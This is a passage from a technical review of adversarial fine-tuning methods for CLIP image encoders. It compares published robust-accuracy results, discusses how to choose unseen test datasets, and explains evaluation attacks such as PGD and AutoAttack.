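| ImageNet | Generated captions | Contrastive | Both | 36.93% |
| Web, 1 million | Web texts | Contrastive | None | 34.94% |
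| Web, 1 million | Web texts | Contrastive | Both | 37.74% |
| Web, 100,000 | Web texts | Contrastive | Both | 31.79% |

Changing only the loss gave slightly worse results. This is unsurprising because a random batch of 256 ImageNet images contains about 33 pairs from the same class. For each pair, the contrastive loss treats one image's text as a wrong match for the other image, even though the two texts are identical.

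Captions made the largest difference. With both regularisers, captioned ImageNet scored 3.05 points more than TeCoA on class names, and the web pairs added only another 0.81. On these numbers, about four fifths of the gain is possible using only ImageNet's photographs, although Xing and colleagues stress the importance of staying close to CLIP's original data. The switch to web pairs changes the texts as well as the images, so their effects can't be fully separated. A run with generated captions on the web images would show whether the images themselves contribute anything.

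The regularisers have different effects on web data. Adding only the output-level one raised robust accuracy from 34.94% to 37.40% and slightly lowered clean accuracy. Adding only the vector-level one left robust accuracy almost unchanged, at 35.01%, but raised clean accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50%. To explain this, Xing and colleagues propose that attacks on noisy web pairs shift image vectors a long way, and that training on these distorted vectors damages the encoder unless the shift is limited.

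Fine-tuning on ImageNet slightly lowers clean accuracy even when the training images are unperturbed. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 unperturbed ImageNet images, average clean accuracy on the 14 datasets fell from 62.03% to 60.46%. With 100,000 unperturbed web pairs, it was 62.14%. TeCoA loses almost 11 points, so most of its loss probably comes from training on perturbed images, though it also trained for longer and on far more data.

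#### A second comparison goes the other way

Cui and colleagues used seven methods to train encoders on ImageNet and then on CC3M, another set of captioned web images. The encoders were ViT-B/16, a CLIP model that divides the image into smaller patches than ViT-B/32 does. Six of the seven methods had lower robust accuracy at 2/255 after training on CC3M. TeCoA fell from 30.18% to 25.90% and FARE from 32.69% to 30.14%. Only PMG-AFT improved, from 31.21% to 32.46%.

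Three of their 16 test datasets are ImageNet and two of its variants, which favours training on ImageNet. This could explain small drops, but it could explain all of TeCoA's fall only if TeCoA had lost about 23 points on each of those three datasets. AdvFLYP, which they trained only on CC3M, reached 28.98%, 3.1 points above TeCoA on the same data but 3.5 below PMG-AFT, the reverse of the order that Xing and colleagues found.

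The two studies use different web collections, encoders and radii, so neither refutes the other. Together they make it hard to argue that training on web images is enough by itself to make robustness transfer better.

### Captions instead of class names

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* added generated captions to adversarial fine-tuning in 2025. Its method, QT-AFT, uses the model InternVL-2.5-8B to write the captions before training starts. The training attack pushes the image's vector away from its original position, as FARE does, while also raising the contrastive loss between the image and its caption.

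On ImageNet images, this attack reduced the average similarity to the caption to 0.091, compared with 0.157 for FARE's attack. It reduced similarity to the class label to 0.171, nearly the same as FARE's attack did. Using captions therefore directs the attack at the picture's other contents as well, without weakening it against the label.

QT-AFT is only slightly more robust than FARE. Cui and colleagues retrained both methods on ViT-B/32 at 2/255 and measured average robust accuracies of 29.86% for QT-AFT and 29.34% for FARE, while QT-AFT's clean accuracy was a point lower. When they repeated this at 1/255, 3/255 and 4/255, QT-AFT led by 0.6 to 0.9 points. TeCoA, which trains with class labels, reached 26.33% at 2/255, so FARE achieves most of QT-AFT's improvement over TeCoA without using any text. Captions seem to help largely because training no longer depends on class labels, and FARE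 doesn't depend on them either.

When Cui and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on CC3M, QT-AFT's lead over FARE was larger, at 2.5 points. This may be because web images tend to show more than one thing, which gives the text more to add, but one comparison on one encoder is weak evidence for that.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that captions describing the properties of objects, through adjectives and adverbs, give more robustness than captions that only name the objects. For texture datasets, whose class names are adjectives, removing the nouns from the captions could help further.

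### Several descriptions of each class

Describing each class once also enriches the texts, and takes less work than captioning every image. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first tested ordinary attacks on six ImageNet animal classes. The attacks perturbed images to make them less similar to "A photo of a" plus the class name, and always succeeded. But the same perturbations lowered the images' similarity to longer descriptions of the class only 64.8% of the time. An encoder trained on such perturbations may learn to resist attacks on one phrase rather than on the meaning of the class.

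The SAFT method uses a language model to describe what each class looks like. It discards the descriptions whose vectors are least similar to the class name's vector, which removes some of the language model's errors, and keeps five. The attack lowers the image's average similarity to these five descriptions, and training raises it. The rest of the loss comes from TGA-ZSR, a 2024 method that is also designed to preserve which parts of an image CLIP matches to the class text.

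When trained on TinyImageNet, SAFT averaged 35.35% robust accuracy on 15 unseen datasets under a 100-step attack at 1/255, compared with 31.50% for TGA-ZSR. Under AutoAttack the gap was smaller, at 30.06% against 28.89%. After one epoch of training on the full ImageNet, the better of two SAFT versions reached 31.67% under the 100-step attack, below PMG-AFT's 32.78%. However, SAFT's clean accuracy was much higher, at 63.69% against 54.99%.

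Five descriptions may not be better than one. Zhang and colleagues tried every number from one to ten on TinyImageNet and three unseen datasets. Average robust accuracy was 50.26% with one description, 45.35% with four, 53.21% with five and 48.62% with six. TGA-ZSR, the method SAFT builds on, averages 47.1% on the same four datasets, and half of the ten settings did worse than that. The three unseen datasets are also among the 15 in the main result, so Zhang and colleagues chose five with the help of results from part of the test.

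TGA-ZSR's robustness is also in dispute. Xing and colleagues trained it on ImageNet and measured 37.93% under a ten-step attack but 0.07% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues measured 28.89% under AutoAttack for their TinyImageNet version. A drop as steep as the one Xing and colleagues found usually means the simpler attack was failing for some technical reason. Until someone explains the difference, SAFT's gains are less certain than those of methods built on TeCoA. SAFT's ViT-L/14 results are best left aside because clean and robust accuracy are identical on three datasets, which would mean the attack never succeeded there.

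### Class hierarchies

ImageNet's class names also belong to a hierarchy, which TeCoA does not use. A wolf is a canine, a canine is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that encoders trained with TeCoA, FARE or PMG-AFT do poorly against attacks on these broader categories, and that perturbations made to confuse broad categories often make the narrow prediction wrong too.

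Their training attack therefore raises the loss at several levels of the tree at once. With level 0 for the original classes and levels 1 to 5 for increasingly broad ones, the combined loss is

$$\sum_{l=0}^{5}\Big(1-\frac{l}{6}\Big)\,L_l,$$

where $L_l$ is the cross-entropy for choosing the right category at level $l$. The original classes count fully and the broadest categories count one sixth. No photograph shows "mammal" in general, so the program represents a broad category by averaging the vectors of the images in the batch that belong to it.

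The method also places all the vectors in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Trees fit well in this space because their number of branches also grows exponentially with depth. Broad categories go near the centre and specific ones near the edge, where the classifier can separate them by much wider margins. Unlike the other methods, this one also trains the last layer of the text encoder.

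Using ViT-B/32 at 1/255, Dong and colleagues report an average robust accuracy of 42.72% under AutoAttack across ImageNet and 14 unseen datasets, compared with 37.62% for TeCoA. Clean accuracy was 62.14%, compared with 52.62%. Training on five different trees over the same classes raised robust accuracy to 43.85%, based on the results for individual datasets, although another of their tables gives 43.18%. With one tree, the method leads their own 2025 method, which uses many additional variants of each image and text, by only half a point.

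Very little of the gain comes from the names of the broader categories. Adding the hierarchy to TeCoA in ordinary flat space raised robust accuracy from 37.62% to 38.16%. Adding weights for the levels, rules for ordering them and separately tuned scaling factors raised it to 39.90%, and moving to hyperbolic space raised it to 42.72%. The plain hierarchy helped much more with recognizing broad categories such as "canine", the task it was built for, where it raised robust accuracy from 47.20% to 55.38%.

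### Measuring which changes in meaning matter

In October 2026, Cui and colleagues introduced textual response-aware guidance (TRAG), which extracts more information from the same short class names. It is designed to find the directions that correspond to changes in meaning, including meanings that no source class expresses, and to penalise shifts in those directions most.

To do so, it calculates how the vector of a class name responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent its words at the text encoder's input. In some directions the text vector moves a lot, and in others it hardly moves. TRAG records this in a matrix for each of the 1,000 class names, with large weights for the responsive directions. For each training image it then averages the matrices, giving most weight to the names that the original CLIP finds most similar to the image. With $M_x$ for the result, the penalty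 is

$$\Delta r^{\top} M_x\,\Delta r,\qquad \Delta r=\frac{f(x+\delta)}{\|f(x+\delta)\|}-\frac{f_0(x)}{\|f_0(x)\|}.$$

If $M_x$ were the identity matrix, this would be FARE's loss on vectors scaled to length one. Cui and colleagues keep the total weight in $M_x$ fixed, so the method only redistributes the penalty between directions. They add this penalty to TeCoA's loss.

On ViT-B/32, trained and tested with perturbations of size 2/255, TRAG averaged 35.09% robust and 59.60% clean accuracy over 16 datasets, compared with 26.33% robust and 49.20% clean for TeCoA. The next most robust method was AGFT, also from 2026, with 33.60% robust and 56.35% clean accuracy. AGFT replaces the class label with the original CLIP's probabilities. Without ImageNet and its two variants, TRAG's lead over AGFT in robust accuracy shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.9.

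Cui and colleagues also ran their training with the identity matrix in place of $M_x$. Robust accuracy was 34.44% and clean accuracy 58.69%, so the information from the text encoder adds only 0.65 points to robust accuracy and 0.91 to clean accuracy. Nearly all of the method's nine-point lead over TeCoA in robust accuracy comes from keeping the encoder's vectors close to the original CLIP's vectors for clean images, and from other differences in training, such as a five-step attack. Xing and colleagues' vector-level regulariser helped TeCoA much less, perhaps because it used the original CLIP's vector for the perturbed image.

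A long list of class names seems unnecessary. With matrices from only CIFAR-10's ten class names, TRAG still beat every competing method in both clean and robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was highest with ImageNet's 1,000 names and slightly lower with the much longer ImageNet-21K list.

### More data and larger encoders

AdvFLYP depends heavily on the amount of data. Going from 100,000 to one million web pairs raised its robust accuracy by about six points, from just below TeCoA's to well above it. Xing and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but they tested only up to a four-hundredth of the number of pairs OpenAI used to train CLIP. Developers could also train on perturbed images during the original pretraining. Zhang and colleagues point out that this takes a great deal of computation, which is why most work in the field fine-tunes an existing CLIP instead.

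A larger encoder can improve robustness more than any of the changes to the texts. In Cui and colleagues' tests at 2/255, moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 raised TeCoA's robust accuracy from 26.33% to 39.99% and TRAG's from 35.09% to 49.54%. TeCoA, the 2022 loss, was thus more robust on the large encoder than TRAG, the newest method, was on the small one.

Dong and colleagues found that a larger encoder was barely more robust. At a radius of 1/255, their large encoder trained with TeCoA had 38.43% robust accuracy, less than a point above the small one, even though its clean accuracy was 14 points higher. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 43.6% robust accuracy for TeCoA on ViT-L/14 at a radius of 2/255, on a similar set of datasets. Their result agrees better with Cui and colleagues and suggests that Dong and colleagues' large encoder was less robust than it could have been.

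### Which averages can be compared

The studies with the best averages on ViT-B/32 use different test datasets and training settings, but all of them include TeCoA, which can serve as a common reference. The results below are for encoders trained and tested at 1/255. The first three rows use AutoAttack, and the last uses two of its component attacks.

| Study and method | Source dataset | Test datasets | Clean | Robust | TeCoA's robust accuracy | Gain |
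|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SAFT | TinyImageNet | 15 unseen | 55.27% | 30.06% | 23.64% | 6.4 |
| Xing and colleagues, AdvFLYP with regularisers | Web pairs | 14 unseen | 55.84% | 37.74% | 32.17% | 5.6 |
| Dong and colleagues, five trees | ImageNet | ImageNet and 14 unseen | 62.49% | 43.85% | 37.62% | 6.2 |
| Cui and colleagues, TRAG | ImageNet | ImageNet and 15 unseen | 63.66% | 44.39% | 38.43% | 6.0 |

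The robust accuracies differ by more than 14 points, but the gains over TeCoA differ by less than one point. So most of the apparent progress from one row to the next comes from differences in how each group trained and tested.

Part of the difference between the two studies' results comes from the choice of datasets. Xing and colleagues include Country211, where robust accuracy is about 3%, while Dong and colleagues include ImageNet and a set of tissue images, where it is far higher. On the 13 datasets that both studies use, AdvFLYP averages 40.4% and the five-tree method 44.2%, gains of 5.9 and 5.8 points over TeCoA. TeCoA's average on those datasets still differs by four points between the studies, and this gap must come from training or from the strength of the attack.

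The ranking of methods is more meaningful within a single study than across studies. Cui and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison, in which TRAG had higher average robust accuracy than AGFT, PMG-AFT, QT-AFT, FARE and TeCoA at every radius from 1/255 to 4/255. Their comparison does not include SAFT or the hierarchical method. On ViT-L/14 at 2/255, TRAG averaged 49.54% robust accuracy, the highest in these studies at that radius, and 70.78% clean accuracy. When trained and tested at 4/255 on ViT-B/32, it averaged 22.18% robust and 54.55% clean accuracy, compared with 13.95% and 37.45% for TeCoA.

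## Choosing datasets the robust training has not seen

The averages compared so far come from suites of 13 to 16 test datasets. Most researchers pick nearly all of their datasets from the same 15.

| Dataset | What the images show | Classes | Chance level | Size in pixels | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 10% | 32×32 | General objects |
| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants, household objects | 100 | 1% | 32×32 | General objects |
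| STL-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 10% | 96×96 | General objects |
| Caltech101 | Objects and animals | 101 | 1% | About 300×200 | General objects |
| Caltech256 | Objects and animals | 256 | 0.4% | Mixed | General objects |
| Oxford Pets | Breeds of cat and dog | 37 | 2.7% | Mixed | Fine-grained |
| Flowers102 | Kinds of flower | 102 | 1% | Mixed | Fine-grained |
| Food101 | Dishes | 101 | 1% | Mixed, up to 512 | Fine-grained |
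| Stanford Cars | Car models | 196 | 0.5% | Mixed | Fine-grained |
| FGVC Aircraft | Aircraft models | 100 | 1% | Mixed | Fine-grained |
| SUN397 | Indoor and outdoor places | 397 | 0.3% | Mixed | Scenes |
| Country211 | Photographs taken in 211 countries | 211 | 0.5% | Mixed | Scenes |
| DTD | Surfaces such as "striped" or "bubbly" | 47 | 2.1% | 300 to 640 | Textures |
| EuroSAT | Land use seen from a satellite | 10 | 10% | 64×64 | Satellite |
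| PatchCamelyon (PCAM) | Lymph-node tissue, with or without tumour | 2 | 50% | 96×96 | Tissue slides |

Ten of these datasets appear in the suites of Wang and colleagues, Schlarmann and colleagues, Xing and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Cui and colleagues, but the suites otherwise differ. Xing and colleagues use Country211 and leave out PCAM, while Schlarmann and colleagues use PCAM and leave out Food101, SUN397 and Caltech256. These differences affect even the average accuracy of random guessing, which would be about 7% on Schlarmann and colleagues' 13 datasets and 3% on Xing and colleagues' 14. PCAM accounts for more than half of the 7%.

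Papers also group the datasets differently. Wang and colleagues call Food101 "domain-specific", while Xing and colleagues call it "fine-grained" and put FGVC Aircraft under "domain-specific" instead. In Xing and colleagues' clean scores, the original CLIP averages 33% on their three domain-specific datasets (aircraft, satellite images and textures). Replacing the aircraft with Food101, as in Wang and colleagues' grouping, raises the average to 54%. A claim about "domain-specific" robustness therefore means little without the names of the datasets.

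### Class overlap with the source dataset

ImageNet already covers many of the classes in the general datasets. In both STL-10 and CIFAR-10, all ten classes except deer have at least one counterpart in ImageNet, though often a narrower one, such as "airliner" for airplane. Of Caltech101's 101 classes, about 35 share a name or synonym with an ImageNet class, and about a dozen more have narrower counterparts.

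Oxford Pets also overlaps heavily with ImageNet, even though it is fine-grained. ImageNet contains 24 or 25 of its 37 classes. These include 22 of the 25 dog breeds, all except the American bulldog, the Havanese and the Shiba Inu. They also include two of the 12 cat breeds, Persian and Siamese, or three if ImageNet's "Egyptian cat" is the same as an Egyptian Mau. Stanford Cars and FGVC Aircraft overlap much less, because ImageNet has general types such as "convertible" but hardly any model names. Even DTD overlaps slightly, since its "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed" correspond to ImageNet's "honeycomb" and "spider web".

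A dataset that shares classes with the robust training data is still useful because its photographs are different, but good robustness on Oxford Pets is weak evidence about new classes. One remedy is to keep all 37 prompts and calculate robust accuracy separately for the shared and the new breeds. The new breeds are mostly cats, which may be harder to tell apart, so the comparison also needs the original CLIP's clean accuracy on each group.

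### Image overlap

Wang and colleagues trained their encoder on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision*. The images come from ImageNet, yet Wang and colleagues counted ImageNet among their 15 zero-shot datasets. Researchers normally test on ImageNet's separate validation images, so the encoder may not have seen the test photographs, but it had trained on a fifth of ImageNet's classes, with photographs from the same collection.

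Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TinyImageNet, which is also in their average, is not a strict zero-shot test. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), which introduced TGA-ZSR, includes the same caveat. In Wang and colleagues' results, leaving out TinyImageNet and ImageNet increases PMG-AFT's lead over the older TeCoA in average robust accuracy from about five points to about six, because TeCoA does comparatively well on the data it trained on.

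Some STL-10 test images could be shrunken copies of images in the 1,000-class ImageNet training set, because both datasets come from the full ImageNet collection. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also come from one collection, of tiny web images, which matters for a second experiment by Wang and colleagues that used CIFAR-100 as the source dataset. Researchers have to check again whether a dataset is unseen each time they change the source dataset.

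CLIP's vectors work poorly for finding copies of images. OpenAI found in 2021 that CLIP gave almost identical vectors to photos of different soccer balls, or of different flowers of one species, but not to some real near-copies. It then trained a separate network to find copies, using pairs of an image and an altered version of it. The same kind of search would work for AdvFLYP, whose image-text pairs come from a public web collection.

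Data used to choose training settings also counts as seen. Xing and colleagues used TinyImageNet to decide when to stop training, so they were right to leave it out of their 14 test datasets.

### Whether the original CLIP can do the task

The task in PCAM is to tell whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. Guessing gives 50%, and the original CLIP scored 53.4% in Wang and colleagues' test of ViT-B/32 and 52.0% in Schlarmann and colleagues' test of ViT-L/14. This is unsurprising, since few people without medical training could do the task from the class names either.

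Robust accuracy can be badly misleading on a dataset with two balanced classes, such as PCAM. An encoder that gives every PCAM image the same answer has a clean accuracy of 50%. Because no perturbation changes its answer, its robust accuracy is also 50%, which would be an excellent result on almost any other dataset in the suite. It is better to leave PCAM scores out of the average and report them separately, next to the chance level.

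A dataset with low clean accuracy can still be used to test robustness if that accuracy is well above chance. In Xing and colleagues' tests, the original CLIP scored 20% on FGVC Aircraft and 15% on Country211, where chance levels are 1% and 0.5%. These scores leave room for an attack to reduce accuracy, but robust accuracy can't be high either, and differences between methods will be small.

### Comparing clean scores with other papers

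Nearly every paper in this field reports clean scores for the original CLIP. Anyone who uses the same encoder and dataset should get about the same scores, so comparing against them is an easy way to check the setup. The scores below are all for ViT-B/32.

| Dataset | Wang and colleagues | Xing and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 32.42% | 86.19% | 88.71% |
| Caltech256 | 84.76% | 82.04% | 84.66% |
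| Oxford Pets | 85.93% | 87.27% | 87.33% |
| Flowers102 | 48.82% | 65.62% | 66.15% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 8.70% | 20.16% | 19.17% |
| EuroSAT | 50.84% | 38.32% | 43.72% |

Wang and colleagues' 32% for the original CLIP on Caltech101 is far too low. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 83.3% with the larger encoder. Wang and colleagues' encoder scored 85% on Caltech256, which has more classes of the same sort, so a weak encoder can't be the reason. The likely cause is a fault in the class names or prompts. Many datasets label their images only with numbers and keep the names in a separate file, and the released version of Flowers102 seems to have no names at all. If a program lists the names in a different order from the numbers, CLIP can recognise a picture correctly and still be marked wrong. Replacing 32% with 86% would raise the original CLIP's average over Wang and colleagues' 16 datasets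 by 3.4 points.

Another oddity in their table of clean scores is that TeCoA has 37.89% on both Stanford Cars and PCAM, and PMG-AFT has 48.24% on both. The PCAM scores are lower than the same encoders' robust accuracies on PCAM (53.68% and 57.64%), which should be impossible because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The table's averages match only if the clean PCAM scores were about 54% and 58%, so this looks like a copying error rather than a fault in the experiment.

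### Prompts

Differences of a few points usually have a more ordinary explanation, and the prompts are the first thing to check. Xing and colleagues use one template, "This is a photo of a" followed by the class name, for all 14 datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues combine each name with a set of templates and average the resulting vectors. Tailoring and averaging prompts gained OpenAI almost five points across 36 datasets, about as much as on ImageNet.

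Tailoring the prompt helps most where the standard template fits badly. "A photo of a striped" is ungrammatical, so DTD's adjectives need a noun such as "texture". EuroSAT's raw class names, which include "SeaLake" and "HerbaceousVegetation", need rewriting as ordinary words, and a phrase such as "a satellite photo of" specifies the kind of image. Such differences in wording could well explain much of the 12-point spread on EuroSAT in the table.

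Better prompts raise the clean accuracy of robust encoders too, and probably their robust accuracy, since an attack has to shift the scores further when the correct class leads by a larger margin.

### Enlarging small images

CIFAR images must be enlarged to seven times their width and height to match CLIP's input size of 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging them affects clean accuracy first. OpenAI noticed that CLIP could produce surprisingly different vectors for the same image of fur or stripes, depending on the resizing method.

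Enlarging the images especially affects robust accuracy, because the experimenter must decide whether the attacker changes an image before or after it is enlarged. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. After enlargement to 224 × 224 it has 150,528, which gives the attacker 49 times as many values to change separately.

Suppose the program enlarges the image by bilinear interpolation, which makes every new pixel a weighted average of old ones. If no old value has changed by more than ε, no new value has either. Every perturbation of the small image therefore corresponds to an allowed perturbation of the large one, but most perturbations of the large image have no counterpart in the small one. With a perfect search, robust accuracy can only be equal or higher when the attacker has to work on the small image. (Bicubic interpolation, another common method, can slightly exceed ε,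 so the argument is then only approximate.)

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 at their original sizes and everything else at 224 by 224. Wang and colleagues report resizing all their images to 224 by 224 during preprocessing, as do Dong and colleagues. So robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 from these papers are not comparable, even at the same radius.

### Sampling error

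Strong attacks are slow, so many researchers attack only part of each dataset. Schlarmann and colleagues used 1,000 images per dataset, as did *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which studies attacks on CLIP's text encoder as well. If the true robust accuracy is $p$ and the sample has $n$ random images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p=0.5$ and $n=1{,}000$, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 3.1 points either way. For $p=0.1$ and the same $n$, it extends 1.9 points. In Wang and colleagues' main results, every robust accuracy on FGVC Aircraft is a multiple of 1/256, which is consistent with a test on 256 images. With that many images, the interval around 50% would extend more than six points either way.

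Averages across datasets vary less. For Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE encoder trained at 4/255, the formula gives an interval of about ±0.75 points around the 13-dataset average at 2/255. This interval accounts only for the random sampling of images, not for the choice of datasets or the variation between training runs of the same method.

Two encoders tested on the same images allow a more precise comparison, because many images are easy or hard for both. Let $b$ be the number of images that only encoder A classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ the number that only encoder B does. The difference in robust accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

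$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b=80$, $c=50$ and $n=1{,}000$, A leads by 3 points with a standard error of 1.1, so the lead is probably real. If both encoders had accuracies near 50% and each were tested on its own random sample, the standard error would be 2.2 and the same lead could easily be due to chance.

Clean and robust accuracy should be measured on the same images. Schlarmann and colleagues measured clean accuracy on whole datasets but robust accuracy on samples, and as a result one of their encoders has higher robust accuracy (50.2%) than clean accuracy (50.0%) on PCAM.

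### What the usual suite lacks

The suite has only one dataset each of textures, satellite images and tissue slides. If an encoder does badly on EuroSAT, the satellite dataset, the results won't show whether the cause is the overhead view, the 64-pixel images or the awkward class names. The suite also has no X-rays, traffic signs or documents.

Recent papers have mostly added new tasks rather than new kinds of images. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) adds MS-COCO, whose photographs can each have several correct labels, and *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) adds tasks on MS-COCO and VOC2010. Cui and colleagues add image–text retrieval, captioning and answering questions about images. These tasks are useful for testing the encoder within larger systems, but MS-COCO and VOC2010 consist of everyday photographs, much like ImageNet's.

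The clearest exception is medical images. In *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment*, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues tested robust encoders on three chest X-ray collections (ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest), and the 2026 paper on class hierarchies repeats the set-up. Because an X-ray can show several conditions at once, they report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random image with a condition scores higher for it than a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

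The encoder in these tests was a different CLIP, pre-trained on radiology, and its adversarial fine-tuning used MIMIC, another collection of chest X-rays. The tests therefore measure whether robustness carries over from one X-ray collection to another, not whether robustness learned on ImageNet photographs carries over to X-rays.

### Assembling a suite

1. Start from the images the encoder will meet in use, and find at least two datasets of each type. RESISC45, with 45 classes of aerial scenes, could join EuroSAT, for example.
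2. Mark every test class as shared with the source dataset or new. Search for copies of the test images in the source dataset and in any data used to tune the training.
3. Fix the class names, the prompts, the resizing method and the size at which the attacker works before testing any robust encoder.
4. Run the original CLIP on the clean images and compare its scores with published ones for the same encoder. Look for a fault if they differ by more than a few points, and keep datasets near chance level out of the average.
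5. Draw one random sample from each dataset, with equal numbers per class if possible. The first 1,000 files won't do, because they often come from only a few classes. Use the same sample for every encoder, clean and attacked, and save the result for each image.
6. Publish the score for each dataset, and keep the source dataset and its variants out of the average for unseen datasets.

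## Attacking the encoder hard enough to trust the score

The robust accuracy score depends as much on the quality of the attack on the test images as on the quality of the encoder. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, that calculating exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, so no known method is fast enough for large networks.

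Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the classifier on the perturbed image and seeing the error, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is robust on that image, because a better search might have succeeded. The published score is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

### PGD, APGD and AutoAttack

Most attacks on image encoders are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). The program calculates how the loss would change with each pixel value, moves every value one step in the harmful direction, and repeats:

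$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel value beyond the radius back to it. "PGD-10" means ten such steps.

More steps don't help much if the steps are too large. Suppose the step size equals the radius and the attack starts from the unaltered image. Each pixel value can then only be at its original level or one radius above or below it. The attack may jump between these levels without ever reaching the values in between, whether it takes ten steps or 100.

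Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its step size automatically, so the user doesn't have to choose one. It starts with large steps and halves them when the loss stops rising, continuing from the best perturbation found so far.

The choice of loss can also make an attack fail. Cross-entropy depends on the classifier's probabilities, which CLIP's scaling factor of about 100 pushes towards 0 and 1. If the correct class leads every other by 0.2 in similarity, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1. The loss is then zero, and the attack loses much of the information about how to change the image. Pear's lead of 0.03 in the fruit example is much too small to cause this, but training can enlarge such leads.

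A second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids probabilities. With $z_k$ for the score of class $k$ and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ for the three highest scores,

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

For the unaltered pear this is −0.03/0.06 = −0.5, and for the perturbed one it is 0.05/0.06 = 0.83. A positive value means a wrong answer. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes neither number. The formula needs at least three classes, so it does not work on PCAM.

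AutoAttack combines four attacks and runs each one only on the images that survived the previous ones:

1. APGD with cross-entropy.
2. APGD with the DLR loss.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
4. Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

Square Attack uses only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. This matters because some defences make the gradients useless without removing the harmful perturbations, a problem known as gradient masking. PGD then fails even though the encoder is easy to fool. Croce and colleagues tested models with AutoAttack and found that almost all had lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported.

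### How large the error can be

Three studies tested ViT-B/32 encoders against both PGD and AutoAttack at a radius of 1/255. Two averaged their results over the same 16 datasets, and the third averaged over 14.

| Study | Encoder | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 10 steps | Original CLIP | 17.38% | 1.74% | 15.6 |
| | TeCoA | 26.96% | 10.33% | 16.6 |
| | PMG-AFT | 31.95% | 17.91% | 14.0 |
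| Yu and colleagues, 100 steps | Original CLIP | 4.90% | 0.09% | 4.8 |
| | TeCoA | 28.06% | 26.55% | 1.5 |
| | PMG-AFT | 32.51% | 30.78% | 1.7 |
| Xing and colleagues, 10 steps | Original CLIP | 3.06% | 0.05% | 3.0 |
| | TeCoA | 33.77% | 32.17% | 1.6 |
| | PMG-AFT | 35.85% | 33.89% | 2.0 |

The middle rows come from *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2026). In Wang and colleagues' 2024 results, PGD overstated robustness by 14 to 17 points. On PCAM, their undefended CLIP scored 51.61% under PGD, almost its clean accuracy, but 0.16% under AutoAttack.

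All three studies used the same public CLIP weights, so CLIP's scores are a good way to compare their attacks. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD was 42.18% in the first study, 2.42% in the second and 0.77% in the third. The first and third studies both used ten steps, so the number of steps can't explain the difference between them. Wang and colleagues write the PGD step with the gradient itself instead of its sign. If their code does the same, the perturbations could be far smaller than the radius allows, but the formula may just be shorthand.

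Attacking the original CLIP before any robust encoder is therefore a useful test of the attack. At 1/255, CLIP's accuracy should fall close to zero on every dataset, and if it doesn't, the attack needs fixing first.

For TeCoA and PMG-AFT, the later studies found PGD scores within two points of AutoAttack's, so a competent PGD attack may be enough to compare such encoders during development. But AutoAttack results differ between studies. TeCoA scored 10.33% in the first study and 26.55% in the second, although both trained it on TinyImageNet at the same radius and reported similar clean accuracy. The first study probably used small samples, but sampling error alone could hardly shift a 16-dataset average by 16 points.

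AutoAttack does not always give the lower score. Yu and colleagues report 18.25% for FARE under PGD and 19.78% under AutoAttack. When an encoder has faced several attacks, the safest score counts an image as correct only if the encoder gets it right under every attack.

### TGA-ZSR: 38% under one attack, 0.07% under another

TGA-ZSR, the method that SAFT extends, shows how misleading PGD can be. It comes from the 2024 paper *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, by the three researchers who also wrote the 2026 study in the table.

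The method uses the vectors that CLIP's image encoder computes for separate patches of the image before combining them into one. ViT-B/32 has 49 such patches. Multiplying each patch's vector by the text vector of the correct class gives a map of where the image matches the text, which the researchers call text-guided attention. With $A$ for the new encoder's map and $A_0$ for the original CLIP's, the loss for one image is

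$$L=-\log p_y(x+\delta)+\alpha\,\|A(x+\delta)-A_0(x)\|_2+\beta\,\|A(x)-A_0(x)\|_2 .$$

The first term is TeCoA's loss. The $\alpha$ term keeps the map of the perturbed image close to the original CLIP's map of the clean image, and the $\beta$ term does the same for the clean image.

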